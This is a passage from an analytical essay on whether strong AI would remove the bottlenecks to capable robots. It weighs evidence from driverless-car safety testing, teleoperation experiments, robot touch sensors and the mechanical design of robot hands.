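A hundred test cars that each drove 200 miles a day would need about two years to cover the distance, while Waymo's present fleet covers it in under four weeks. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven earlier. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people as they expand. A brilliant AI could search for dangerous situations in simulation, but it couldn't make rare crashes happen often enough on real roads to measure them quickly.

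Regulation seems to explain less of the delay, at least for cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 test miles for each phase, which Waymo's fleet now drives in about two hours. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, six have received permits to test without one, and only three have ever received permits to deploy driverless cars. If permits were the main obstacle, more companies would probably be waiting with finished cars. Trucks, however, faced a legal barrier that better AI could not have removed, because California banned driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) until April 2026.

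Developers probably spent most of the 11 years before the Phoenix service making the software good enough, and strong AI would have shortened that period a great deal. It would have helped less with the later work of collecting evidence and getting permission. Even now, IIHS notes that no car can drive itself under all conditions, and Waymo's remote staff still help cars that run into problems.

### Falling robots and the case for wheels

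Safety is also the main argument against walking robots in workplaces. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warns in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that a full-size humanoid is dangerous when it falls. People's springy tendons store energy as they walk and return it at the next step. Most humanoids are stiff, and their motors add a lot of energy whenever they start to lose balance. If the robot falls anyway, its legs can swing freely with that energy and hit whatever is nearby.

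Videos of people standing beside small humanoids are misleading, because the danger grows quickly with size. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times as much energy to keep its balance. If it falls, it releases 16 times the energy, because eight times the mass drops twice as far. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 80 cm releases about 550 joules, as much as a 20 kg sack of cement dropped from nearly three metres.

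Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from any full-size walking robot. He has a commercial interest, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but the physics behind his advice doesn't depend on that. A commenter who evidently works for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that companies can keep robots in separate work areas for now, and called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely work outside them. Brooks, who had once been too close to a Digit when it fell, told the commenter not to expect one that soon.

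Most factories can avoid the problem by using wheels. Their floors are flat, and a low, wide base won't topple when the power fails. Where a building has steps, engineers can add a ramp or a lift, which is a simple example of premise 4. Brooks expects future "humanoids" to have wheels instead of feet. Legs would matter more on building sites and rough ground. Lee and colleagues point out that wheeled and tracked machines can't cross much of the Earth's land.

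A fully automated factory would have no people for a falling robot to injure, so Brooks's warning is most relevant to homes and to the interim stage in which AI-directed people work alongside robots. It gives little reason to expect mobility to delay the industrial explosion once factories can run without people.

### How much carries over to hands

Robot mobility is more advanced than manipulation. Robots can already outrun people, and wheeled machines can do much of the moving a factory needs. But robot hands still drop parts and fail to turn objects that a child could turn.

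The walking precedent applies best to short tasks with rigid parts and a clear measure of success. Ma and colleagues' peg-fitting robot is the closest parallel, because it trained on one simulated shape and then fitted several kinds of real connector. The precedent is a much weaker guide to handling cloth or cables, or to working inside a crowded machine, where there are more contacts and the final position of every piece matters. It does show that a simulator can leave out a lot of physics and still be useful, so the flaws in today's contact models don't prove that robot dexterity will take decades.

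Proving that a robot hand is reliable would probably take less time than the experience with driving suggests. Factories are private, though workplace safety rules still apply, and a dropped bolt usually costs little. A robot that attempts a grasp every ten seconds can complete 3,000 attempts in a little over eight hours. If none failed, that would show with 95% confidence that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts at that job. Comparable evidence about serious car crashes takes millions of miles of driving.

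For control, though, driving is too optimistic a precedent, because a driver has to avoid touching things and a hand has to touch them to do its job. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* adds that homes and construction sites vary far more than highways do. Cars also already had working controls and millions of people who could demonstrate good driving. Robot hands don't yet have an equivalent, so if weak AI was the main reason driverless cars took so long, solving cognition would remove a smaller share of the delay for hands.

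## Remote-controlled robots as a test of mind against machine

A person can test a car's body by getting in and driving. The nearest equivalent for a robot is teleoperation, which makes it the best available test of premise 2. An operator's success shows that the arm and gripper are good enough for the job. (The robot's sensors may not be, if the operator was standing beside it and watching directly.)

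As Binder accepts, though, an operator's performance shows only the minimum the machine can do. The controls may not pass on force, touch or depth, which makes the operator clumsy. A delay between command and picture forces the operator to move a little, wait and look. An AI could run inside the robot, read its joint sensors directly and practise for months. It remains unclear how far better control could raise performance above that minimum.

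### Nuclear plants, the seabed, surgery and hooks

Besides nuclear manipulators, Binder points to robotic surgery and to underwater structures built with remote-controlled submersibles. Mistakes in this work have serious consequences, so it is good evidence that machines can do skilled jobs. But Binder says remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, so these examples don't show that the machines were fast or cheap enough to compete with a worker at an ordinary bench.

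The split-hook prosthesis, two rigid fingers worked by a cable, is a cleaner test of the gripper than a remote-controlled robot, because the wearer has a normal brain, no transmission delay and a natural shoulder. Amputees farm and weld with it, which shows that a very crude gripper is enough for a lot of work when the brain and body controlling it are good. However, many wearers also have a natural hand to help, and their work provides little evidence about whether a robot's arm is good enough.

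Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) competed in the finals of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a 2022 contest for remote-controlled robots, with a two-armed robot on wheels. It used hydraulics to pass the forces on its gripper to the operator's glove. The robot completed all ten tasks and finished third, with 14.5 points out of 15.

### What operators lack

The best-known case against premise 2 is the list of weaknesses behind Holson's household challenges: no wrist force, little finger control, no touch and low precision. Brooks endorsed the list completely. But much of it describes a bad connection between the person and the robot:

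- **Wrist force.** Developers had no good standard way to let operators feel the force on the robot's wrist. This matters for doors, because a hand that pulls hard in slightly the wrong direction slips off the handle.
- **Finger control.** Operators could do little more than open and close the hand. Holson had worked in 2008 on a robot with a 22-jointed hand on one arm and a big two-fingered gripper on the other. The hand was so hard to control that he used the gripper for most remote tasks.
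- **Precision.** Holson suspected that the operators, more than the trained models, were the reason robots were accurate only to about 1 to 3 cm.

An AI might be able to use all 22 joints of a robot hand that a human operator can't fully control. The lack of touch sensors is the only problem that clearly lies in the hardware.

Holson later told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots used a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors. Holson explained that a camera near the fingers can show how the rubber and the object deform, which gives a rough idea of the force.

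Experiments confirm that poor controls can make a capable machine look clumsy. In *KinesCeTI* (2025), participants failed 320 times when a camera tracked their free hands and 29 times when they wore a force-feedback glove. The test used virtual objects, so robot hardware can't explain the difference. *Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* (2026) found that torque feedback let people flip boxes 3.3 times as often as without it, at 71% of the speed of ordinary human demonstrations. *DEX-Mouse* (2026) found that operators worked faster and succeeded more often with a robot hand attached to their own arm than with the same hand under remote control, probably because they didn't have to translate their movements into the robot's workspace.

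### Bare hands against remote control

*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful direct comparison. People did ten household tasks, including folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice, 40 times with each method. Of the three standard remote methods, one used virtual-reality controls and two used "leader" arms, which the operator moves by hand while the robot copies them. In one of the leader-arm systems, motors pushed back to convey the forces on the robot.

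The fourth remote method added guidance from a neural network trained on recordings of the same tasks. When the network predicted a failure, the leader arms gently resisted the operator and pushed towards a safer movement. The times below are the sums of the average times for all ten tasks, and they leave out failed attempts:

| Method | Total time | Compared with bare hands | Failures in 400 attempts |
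|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 137 s | 1× | 3 |
| Virtual-reality controls | 1,465 s | 10.7× | 91 |
| Leader arms | 1,090 s | 8.0× | 72 |
| Leader arms with force feedback | 990 s | 7.2× | 40 |
| Leader arms with learned guidance | 844 s | 6.2× | 6 |

Force feedback went with far fewer failures but only slightly faster work. Learned guidance gave the most interesting result for premise 2. The robot's body was no better than before, but people using it with guidance failed almost as rarely as people using their hands, so most of the earlier failures must have come from control. Guidance improved speed much less, and the robot still took six times as long as a person. The arms, the grippers or the controls could explain the slowness, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

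Other measurements show a large gap, though its size varies. *DexViTac* (2026) reports that a demonstration took an average of 13.1 seconds by hand and 112.3 seconds by teleoperation, almost nine times as long. But its hourly totals imply a ratio of only about three, so one of the figures is probably wrong. On a contact-rich task in *MimicTouch* (2023), 83% of demonstrations were usable when people worked by touch, compared with 59% and 38.5% for two kinds of teleoperation.

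Surgery allows a better-controlled comparison, because a robot can hold the same instrument as the surgeon. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues, 2026), 16 people, from novices to eye surgeons, steered an instrument to five targets inside a simulated eye. Everyone reached every target without injuring the retina or lens, both by hand and through the robot. The task was too easy to reveal any difference in reliability, but it took three times as long through the robot.

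Some of that slowness was deliberate. The handle had to turn three degrees to turn the instrument by one, and the operator could aim the instrument or push it deeper but not do both at once. Scaling down movements is one of the main reasons to use a robot in eye surgery, because a surgeon's hand trembles by 0.1 to 0.2 mm and some structures inside the eye measure only a few hundredths of a millimetre. The handle gave no force feedback, and the participants were still getting faster after four attempts, so three times is probably not the best that people could do with this robot.

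### A rough ceiling on what better control could add

To estimate how much a better controller could gain, it helps to separate the gripper from everything else. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Manipulation Interface*, did this by having the same person arrange cups in three ways for 15 minutes each: with bare hands, with a robot-style gripper held in the hand, and by steering a robot with a kind of 3D joystick. The person worked at 48% of bare-hand speed with the hand-held gripper, which was more than three times as fast as the robot. If bare hands have a speed of 1, then:

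- The gripper accounts for a slowdown of 1 / 0.48 ≈ 2.1 times.
- The robot's speed was below 0.48 / 3 = 0.16.
- The arm, the controls and the delay together account for a further slowdown of at least 3 times.

Suppose a perfect controller removed all of the last slowdown and none of the first. The robot would then work at about 48% of bare-hand speed, roughly 3.5 times as fast as Zhou and colleagues' operators with force feedback, who reached about 14%. For the $30,000 robot in Binder's estimate, that speedup would cut the payback time from about ten months to three. Better control would therefore make a big economic difference even if robots stayed slower than human hands.

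This ceiling is very rough. It may be too high because a person carried the gripper by hand and could feel forces through its handle, while a robot arm may be slower or stiffer. It may be too low because an AI could learn to use a two-fingered gripper better than people do. The ceiling also depends on the task. Box flipping depends more on force than on fingers, and operators with torque feedback already exceeded 48% of human speed on that task.

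*FOMI* (2026) reports a similar difference. Using the same force-feedback device, people recorded an average of 17.8 successful demonstrations in ten minutes when they held the gripper themselves, but 8.4 when they controlled a robot. This implies that the arm and remote control slowed people by a factor of about 2.1, somewhat less than in the cup test.

Trained policies have already gained part of this extra speed. π0.7 only equalled expert operators' first attempts at folding shirts with unfamiliar arms, but a robot can surpass its operators with practice. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a policy learned to insert an Ethernet plug through reinforcement learning on 15 minutes of robot data. Its median attempt took 66 time steps, compared with 146 for human operators using the same kind of robot, and half of its attempts were faster than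 every human demonstration. This result covers only the insertion itself, but it shows that a robot can work faster than its operators even on a fairly precise, contact-rich task.

Some robots are slow because they copy slow people. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, sped up recorded movements to match the pace of faster demonstrators. Their robot then stacked cups in 3.5 seconds instead of 6.0 and succeeded just as often, in 29 of 30 attempts. They also replaced the software that turns a policy's commands into joint movements. With the new software, even a policy trained at the original pace folded a towel in 97% of attempts, up from 13%, so most of the earlier failures came from the software, though they might easily have been blamed on the arm.

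But hardware matters too. In *DexWrist* (2025), a better robot wrist reduced the operator time needed for successful demonstrations by 39% to 69% on some tasks. For a drawer task, the average fell from 57 seconds to 30. The operators' intelligence hadn't changed, so this counts against Binder's statement that hardware isn't the bottleneck, at least for speed. It also mildly supports premise 3, because the solution was an improved part that engineers already knew how to build.

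### Tasks that defeat a skilled operator

When even a skilled operator can't do a task with a remote-controlled robot, the problem may be the controls rather than the robot's body. In Chi and colleagues' second task, the problem was the joystick. Their operator tried to toss objects with the remote-controlled robot and never succeeded in 15 minutes. The same person could do it with the hand-held gripper at 64% of bare-hand speed, and a robot later learned to toss objects from recordings made that way.

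The body is clearly the limit when the robot is the wrong size or shape for the task. Physical Intelligence's gripper was wider than the shirt sleeve, so no operator or AI could have steered it inside. That limit may not last long, since the company planned to fix the problem in its next version.

Sensing is the limit when a job depends on information that the robot never collects. Suppose an operator has to use the robot to start a nut on a bolt behind a panel, out of view of any camera. If the robot can't sense whether the threads have caught, neither a better operator nor a better AI will help. A force sensor in the wrist might solve the problem without any change to the fingers.

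Teleoperation reveals least about moving an object within one hand. Holson's harder challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II* include turning to page 67 of a paperback and sorting five playing cards while holding them. A two-fingered gripper has no spare fingers to move the cards while it holds them. A hand with 22 joints might sort them, but if the operator can't control the joints separately, a failed attempt reveals almost nothing about the hand. For these tasks, engineers have to examine the hand's sensors and mechanics directly.

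## Touch: what people feel and what robots can sense

Rodney Brooks thinks a lack of touch limits robots in far more than jobs done out of sight, such as starting a nut behind a panel. In September 2025 he argued that today's humanoids won't learn to use their hands well, because the companies training them are collecting the wrong data. If he is right, existing robots lack sensors they need, which would weaken premise 2. Premise 3 would also require a kind of recording that hardly anyone has made.

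### Brooks's argument

Brooks argues that engineers already knew how to capture the right signal in each of machine learning's three great successes, which are speech, images and text. Telephone companies had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and speech software still splits recordings into short frames and frequency bands before any learning begins. Networks that label photographs have early layers modelled on the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to store language and send it elsewhere.

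Touch has no such history, and nobody can record how a ripe tomato feels and play it back to someone in another city. Because human dexterity depends on touch, Brooks concludes that a network trained on video of people's hands is missing the most important information. He named Figure and Tesla as companies relying on video alone.

His evidence comes mainly from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who has studied human touch for decades at Umeå University in Sweden. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In one of Johansson's videos, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In another, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it round, and takes four times as long.

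The demonstration is weaker evidence than Brooks needs. The woman did light the match, and Brooks told one commenter that he thinks current methods won't learn such tasks at all, and that his claim isn't about speed. She had also relied on touch all her life, and another commenter pointed out that losing a sense you depend on is different from learning a task without it. A third mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognise several objects by feel and pull out the right one.

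Another objection is that the same argument would have ruled out language models, which learned to write about tomatoes without ever encountering one. Brooks's own reasoning suggests that the two cases differ because writers put into words what readers need to know, while someone filming a pair of hands doesn't try to show how hard they squeeze. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network can infer that force from the video anyway.

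### How skin prevents a slip

The hand has four main types of touch receptor. *Surface strain measurements of fingertip skin under shearing* gives the shares for the first three:

- Meissner corpuscles respond when the skin moves or changes shape, especially at 5 to 50 vibrations a second. They supply about half the touch fibres in a fingertip.
- Merkel cells respond to steady pressure and to edges, and supply about a quarter.
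- Pacinian corpuscles lie deeper and pick up fast vibrations, best at 200 to 300 a second. They supply less than 10%.
- Ruffini endings respond to stretching of the skin.

Together they let people judge how hard to grip whatever they pick up. If a finger supports 1 newton of a glass's weight and the coefficient of friction *μ* is 0.5, it has to press with at least 2 newtons. *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction* (Zangrandi, D'Alonzo and colleagues, 2021) reports that people use only 10% to 40% more than the minimum, or 2.2 to 2.8 newtons here. This avoids tiring the hand or breaking the glass, but it leaves little room for error. If condensation lowers *μ* to 0.35, the minimum rises to almost 2.9 newtons and the glass starts to slide.

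Skin detects this before the glass has moved much, because a fingertip begins to slip at its edges while the centre still sticks. In *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation*, Delhaye, Jarocka and colleagues (2021) slid a glass plate across people's fingertips, filmed the skin through the glass and recorded the signals of single nerve fibres. Fibres linked to Meissner corpuscles fired as a wave of compressed skin passed over them, mostly before the whole fingertip slipped. Both the wave and the signal came earlier on more slippery glass. The recordings covered only 13 fibres of this type, but they fit older findings that people with numbed fingers often drop things despite gripping harder.

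The response is also fast. Zangrandi and colleagues put the first muscle reflex at 25 to 50 milliseconds after a disturbance and a second, more sophisticated one at 50 to 70. An object in free fall drops about 2.4 cm in 70 milliseconds and 28 cm in 240 milliseconds, the longest delay that π0.7 can tolerate.

### How robot touch sensors compare

Most robot touch sensors measure how a soft material changes shape. In a resistive sensor, pressure changes how easily electricity flows through the material. A capacitive sensor has two conducting layers with a soft insulator between them, and pressing the layers together increases the charge they can store. In a magnetic sensor, a chip detects the movement of small magnets in a flexible pad above it, including movement caused by sideways forces.

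Camera-based sensors film the inside of a soft gel or membrane, and software estimates the force from how the material deforms. Zhang (2026), in *新型机器人夹爪实现象鼻般的灵敏触觉*, describes a sensor from King's College London that can detect a force of 0.25 newtons and has a silicone tip that costs about 66 cents to make.

In *TacO*, Zorin, Si and colleagues (2026) compared six sensors, including a microphone that picks up vibrations, but no capacitive ones. These are the figures for five of them:

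| Sensor | Sensing points | Readings per second | Time to reach 90% of full reading | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single resistive pad | 1 | On demand | 0.02 s | $5 |
| Resistive grid | 384 | 20–100 | 0.17 s | $35 |
| Magnetic | 5 | 100 | 0.03 s | $35 |
| Camera-based | 76,800 | 60 or 120 | 0.13 s | $965 |
| Contact microphone | 1 | 44,100 | 0.04 s | $27 |

A human fingertip has up to 241 touch fibres per square centimetre and the palm about 58, according to estimates cited in *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping*. The camera-based sensor has about 20,000 points per square centimetre, roughly 80 times as many as the fingertip. But at 120 images a second, it can't follow vibrations faster than 60 a second, so it misses the ones that Pacinian corpuscles detect best. The microphone picks those up easily but doesn't show where on the finger they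 came from. Skin provides both spatial detail and vibration sensing over the whole hand.

Coverage and durability are the larger problems. Zorin and colleagues pressed most of the sensors 60 times over an hour. The single pad gave the most consistent readings, while the grid's resting value and the magnetic sensor's readings drifted. An hour of gentle pressing is a very short test for a part that would have to handle castings for months and, unlike skin, can't grow back as it wears. *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports distorted readings, calibration that drifts from one device to another, and a lack of dense sensing in the palm.

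### What robots can do without touch

Physical Intelligence's household robots are the best evidence against Brooks's claim that current methods can't learn ordinary human dexterity at all. He had recommended Holson's challenges as examples of such dexterity, and the robots completed most of them with cameras alone. His claim therefore looks wrong, but the robots still failed almost half the time, so touch might have made them more reliable.

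Figure has moved towards Brooks's position. The month after his essay, it unveiled a robot whose fingertips can detect a weight of three grams, as Popular Science reported in *Robot hands are becoming more human*.

### The same robot with and without touch

The clearest way to measure the value of touch is to train the same policy twice on the same demonstrations, once with the touch readings and once without. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) did this at the Toyota Research Institute for *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*. They fitted a two-fingered gripper with cheap resistive grids and ran 1,000 trials. For three tasks, they also tested the robot without the camera on its wrist, leaving it with more distant views:

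| Task | With wrist camera | With wrist camera and touch | No wrist camera | Touch, no wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a rigid block | 60% | 60% | – | – |
| Placing a sponge without squashing it | 76% | 88% | – | – |
| Placing a block in a tight space | 50% | 63% | – | – |
| Putting a straw through a lid | 43% | 65% | – | – |
| Inserting a plug | 33% | 50% | 15% | 47% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 47% | 65% | 22% | 72% |
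| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 50% | 72% | 22% | 82% |

Touch made no difference to placing a rigid block, and the gains on the other two placing tasks were small enough to be due to chance. Touch helped much more with the straw, even though the robot could see the hole. It helped most inside the bag, where the fingers block the view of whatever they are holding.

A wrist camera supplied part of the same information. Adding one to a robot without touch raised success by 18 to 28 percentage points, while adding touch instead raised it by 32 to 60. This helps explain how Physical Intelligence's robots got so far with cameras close to their fingers. (Yang and colleagues used one kind of robot and trained each policy only once, so the exact percentages could easily change.)

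Touch also matters when two objects look identical. Zorin and colleagues had a robot lift a can that was sometimes empty and sometimes full of marbles. Policies without touch tended to close the gripper to an average width for both, while those with touch learned a different width for each.

Niu and colleagues tested harder tasks using two robot hands with 22 degrees of freedom each. Removing touch from their policy cut its average score on six tasks from 65% to 42%. Its score fell from 96% to 76% for turning a page, but roughly halved for pulling out a card (70% to 34%) and opening a lock (47% to 23%). Even with touch, it scored only 35% for screwing in a light bulb.

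Robots can do without touch when placing solid objects in plain view, and often when the force is visible in how something bends. They need touch, or some other measure of force, when the contact is hidden or the weight is unknown, and probably whenever a job with tight tolerances has to succeed almost every time. These jobs include a lot of assembly work. Ma and colleagues' peg-fitting robot, for example, was far more reliable with force readings from its fingertips.

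### Sensors, data or learning?

For simple grippers, touch sensors already seem good enough to be very useful. In a test that involved turning a container on a table, the policy with a $5 pad succeeded in eight of ten attempts and the one with a $965 camera-based sensor in seven, which is effectively a tie. Part of a sensor's benefit may come from better grip rather than sensing. Zorin and colleagues found that soft, high-friction pads improved lifting and plug insertion even when the policy ignored their readings.

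Learning to use touch data is a bigger weakness, because adding the data can make a policy worse. When Niu and colleagues added touch readings to the standard policy π0.5 in a simple way, its average score fell from 17% to 6%. Zorin and colleagues compared two ways of processing readings from the same resistive grid, using the same demonstrations, and success at lifting the can was 85% with one and 45% with the other. In *SimpleTouch* (2026), a better design averaged 77.5% on six tasks, compared with 45.2% for the best rival that also had no earlier training on touch.

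This partly supports Brooks's point about preparing the signal, although Yang and colleagues got their large gains by treating touch readings as small images and feeding them to a network first trained on photographs. Many policies also use touch far too slowly. Those in *TacO* recalculated their movements only every 1.6 seconds, which is too slow to catch a slip however fast the sensor is.

Touch data is also scarce. *TacMind* (2026) trained a touch model on 40 hours of recordings, and Niu and colleagues collected 100 hours. By comparison, Dyna had a million hours of video. DoNews's *机器人补上"最后一厘米"，触觉的战争打响了* (2026) reports that Mu Yao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried to build touch datasets with several institutions, found it heartbreaking and turned to simulation.

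Video is useful but incomplete training data, contrary to Brooks's claim that it is the wrong data. Niu and colleagues trained versions of their policy on 22,889 hours of human video, on their 100 hours of robot recordings that included touch, on both, and on neither. They then trained every version on the test tasks. The average score was 18% with neither, 34% with the robot recordings alone, 45% with the video alone and 65% with both. A small amount of touch data therefore improved performance substantially once the policy had learned general hand movements from video.

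Some robots may need touch only while they are learning. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a policy with touch sensors averaged 79.5% on four tasks. A second policy learned to copy it using cameras alone and averaged 77.5%, compared with 61.5% for one trained without touch. A factory could put delicate sensors on a few training robots and leave them off the rest, at least for jobs where cameras capture enough.

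Strong AI would probably fix the learning problems first, since designing better networks can be done on computers. The shortage of data also looks manageable, because a hundred robots with comparable sensors could record 100 hours of data in an hour. Brooks, who expects deployable robot dexterity to remain far below that of human hands beyond 2036, has a stronger case about hardware. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would still need touch signals to learn from, and no robot in these experiments had anything like skin across its palm and the sides of its fingers. Engineers would have to build that covering and then test how many months it lasts in factory work.

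## Hands and actuators: the mechanical limits

Even with perfect skin, a robot hand needs motors, gears and joints that survive the work. Premise 2 assumes that good enough hands already exist. If they don't, premise 3 holds only if AI labour helps produce them soon. How soon that happens depends on whether the remaining problems call for clever design or for better materials and long tests.

### Why a hand is harder to build than an arm

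A robot arm can do most jobs with six or seven joints spread over nearly a metre. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* counts roughly 22 degrees of freedom in a human hand, which is much smaller. Smaller motors are only a partial solution, because halving every dimension of an electric motor cuts its torque (twisting force) to roughly a tenth.

The hand also takes most of the impacts, because fingers constantly touch objects while the arm mostly moves through empty air. Karl Price, an engineer at Boston Dynamics who works on the Atlas humanoid, says the challenge is to match the slimness, force and touch of a human hand in a robot hand that doesn't break when it hits a table or the robot falls on it.

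Improving one of these qualities usually makes another worse. A thicker finger is stronger but can't reach into tight spaces, and an extra joint adds another part that can break. Price's colleague Alberto Rodriguez told IEEE Spectrum that "hands are a ruthless design trade-off" (quoted in Dave Lee's *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, 2026). Rodriguez thinks many current designs give up reliability and ease of manufacture. IEEE Spectrum itself concluded that hands that fit everything into a human-sized space are, for now, good only for research and demos.

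### What gears do to a finger

Gears let a weak motor exert a large force. With a gear ratio of *N*, the motor turns *N* times for each turn of the joint. Ignoring friction:

joint torque = N × motor torque

apparent inertia = N² × rotor inertia

A motor's rotor is the part that spins, and its inertia is its resistance to changes in speed. With a gear ratio of *N*, the rotor's apparent inertia at the joint is multiplied by *N*², because a push on the finger reaches the rotor *N* times weaker but must accelerate it *N* times as much as the joint. A ratio of 100 therefore multiplies torque by 100 and apparent inertia by 10,000.

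Suppose a finger is 8 cm long and weighs 30 grams. To an object that touches the fingertip, the finger alone feels like a loose 10-gram weight. Suppose also that its motor has a rotor inertia of 3 × 10⁻⁸ kg·m² and 0.0005 newton metres of friction. The gear ratio then has these effects:

| Gear ratio | Weight the rotor seems to add at the fingertip | Push needed to overcome motor friction | Motor heat for the same steady grip, relative to a ratio of 100 |
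|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 g | 0.06 N | 100 times |
| 100 | 47 g | 0.6 N | Same |
| 200 | 188 g | 1.3 N | One quarter |

At a gear ratio of 100, the rotor seems almost five times as heavy as the finger. When the finger hits the edge of a table, the gear teeth have to stop that rotor, and they may break. The motor also can't detect a push weaker than 0.6 newtons. People holding the slippery glass described earlier grip it with only 0.2 to 0.8 newtons more than the minimum needed to hold it, so the motor could miss most of that margin. A touch sensor on the fingertip would detect those weaker forces, but it wouldn't soften the impact, which is over before the motor can react.

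Low gearing avoids these problems but produces a lot of heat. A motor with a tenth of the gearing needs ten times the current for the same grip, and heat rises with the square of the current. Honda says its new hand can exert 50 newtons at the fingertip for up to 150 seconds, and heat is probably the reason for the time limit. A larger motor would run cooler, but it wouldn't fit in a finger.

### Motors in the fingers or tendons from the forearm

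One solution is to put the motors in the forearm, where many human finger muscles are, and pull the joints with cables. *NEO's Hands* (2026), from the humanoid robot company 1X, describes a hand that works this way, with gear ratios of about 5 to 15. Its peak torque at the base of a finger is 2.6 newton metres, so at those ratios a motor has to supply between 0.17 and 0.52 newton metres, far too much for one that fits inside a finger. The light fingers give way when someone slaps them or shuts them in a drawer.

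Tendons bring their own problems, starting with friction. When a cable slides round a bend, the force that reaches the far end is:

force delivered = force applied × e^(−μθ)

Here *μ* is again the coefficient of friction, and *θ* is the total angle of the bends in radians. With a *μ* of 0.1 and bends that add up to 180 degrees, 73% of the motor's pull reaches the finger. If the wrist then bends the cable by another 90 degrees, only 62% does, so the grip weakens even though the motor is pulling just as hard. Friction also makes contact forces travelling back to the motor harder to detect, which undoes some of the benefit of low gearing.

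Tendons also stretch. If a 30 cm tendon stretches by half a percent and pulls 1 cm from the centre of the joint, the joint moves by about 9 degrees and the tip of an 8 cm finger misses its target by 12 mm. 1X says its hand is accurate to 0.2 mm, which is possible only because the hand measures and corrects the position of every joint. Tendons must also carry large loads. Producing a torque of 2.6 newton metres at the same 1 cm distance requires a pull of 260 newtons, about the weight of 26 kg, on a thin cord that rubs against its guides at every bend.

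The alternative is to build the motors into the fingers, as companies such as Sharpa and Wuji do. Robotics engineers often call this direct drive, although there may be gears between the motor and the joint. According to *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, these companies make very small motors, use heavy gearing, and rely on software to make the fingers yield when something pushes them. This removes the long tendons but puts weight, heat and delicate gears in the fingers, where the robot hits things.

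### Today's hands compared

Boston Dynamics also chose motors in the joints for the new Atlas hand it presented in October 2026. It has four fingers, counting the thumb, and is about the size of a large human hand, according to Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026). Tesla, like 1X, moved its motors to the forearm, as The Decoder reports in *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors*. The table separates the figures that each company has published from its plans:

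| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Motors | Published | Promised or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas (Boston Dynamics) | 13 | In the joints | Carries over 45 kg; touch sensors on fingertips and palm | Mass production and cheap repair |
| NEO (1X) | 22, plus 3 in the wrist | In the forearm | Up to 45 N at the end of a finger; touch sensors; "millions" of test cycles | 10,000 hands in 2026, with hundreds made by July |
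| Optimus (Tesla) | 22, plus 3 in the forearm | In the forearm | Soft cover on fingers and palm | At launch: finished touch sensing, fine tendon control, a lighter forearm |
| Honda | 16 driven joints | – | 50 N for up to 150 s; over 450,000 test cycles | Still in development |
| Sharpa Wave | 22 | In the joints | About 1,000 touch points per fingertip; often over $50,000 | – |

The force figures measure different things. Atlas's 45 kg is a load the hand can carry, and a heavy object can hang from hooked fingers. NEO's 45 newtons is the force at one fingertip, equal to the weight of about 4.6 kg, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which hand is stronger. The three-gram sensitivity of Figure's fingertips doesn't measure how hard they can press or how long they last.

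Boston Dynamics decided against a fifth finger for Atlas because its staff concluded that it wasn't worth three more actuators. They had strapped their little fingers to their ring fingers for a day to find out what they could no longer do, as Фокин (2026) reports in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца*. The company used 13 identical actuators, ran no fragile cables through the joints and slightly reduced the grip force, according to Губайловский in *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида*. A technician can replace a broken actuator as a single module.

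A rough calculation shows why a company would be so careful about extra joints. Suppose each actuator has a 1% chance of failing in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is:

1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12% for 13 actuators

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22% for 25 actuators

A robot with two 25-actuator hands would need a repair in about 40% of months. More joints are worth having only if they let the robot do enough extra work to make up for the time lost to repairs.

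Boston Dynamics' change of hand for Atlas is mixed evidence for premise 2. In October 2025, Rodriguez told Popular Science that Atlas could grasp almost anything with its three-fingered hand, which had seven degrees of freedom. About a year later the company replaced that hand because it was good at holding objects but not at manipulating them. The new one can turn an object between its fingers, or hold a drill and squeeze the trigger. So the old hardware did limit Atlas, contrary to Binder's view. But Boston Dynamics raised that limit in about a year without an AI that could do all desk work, which is some evidence for premise 3.

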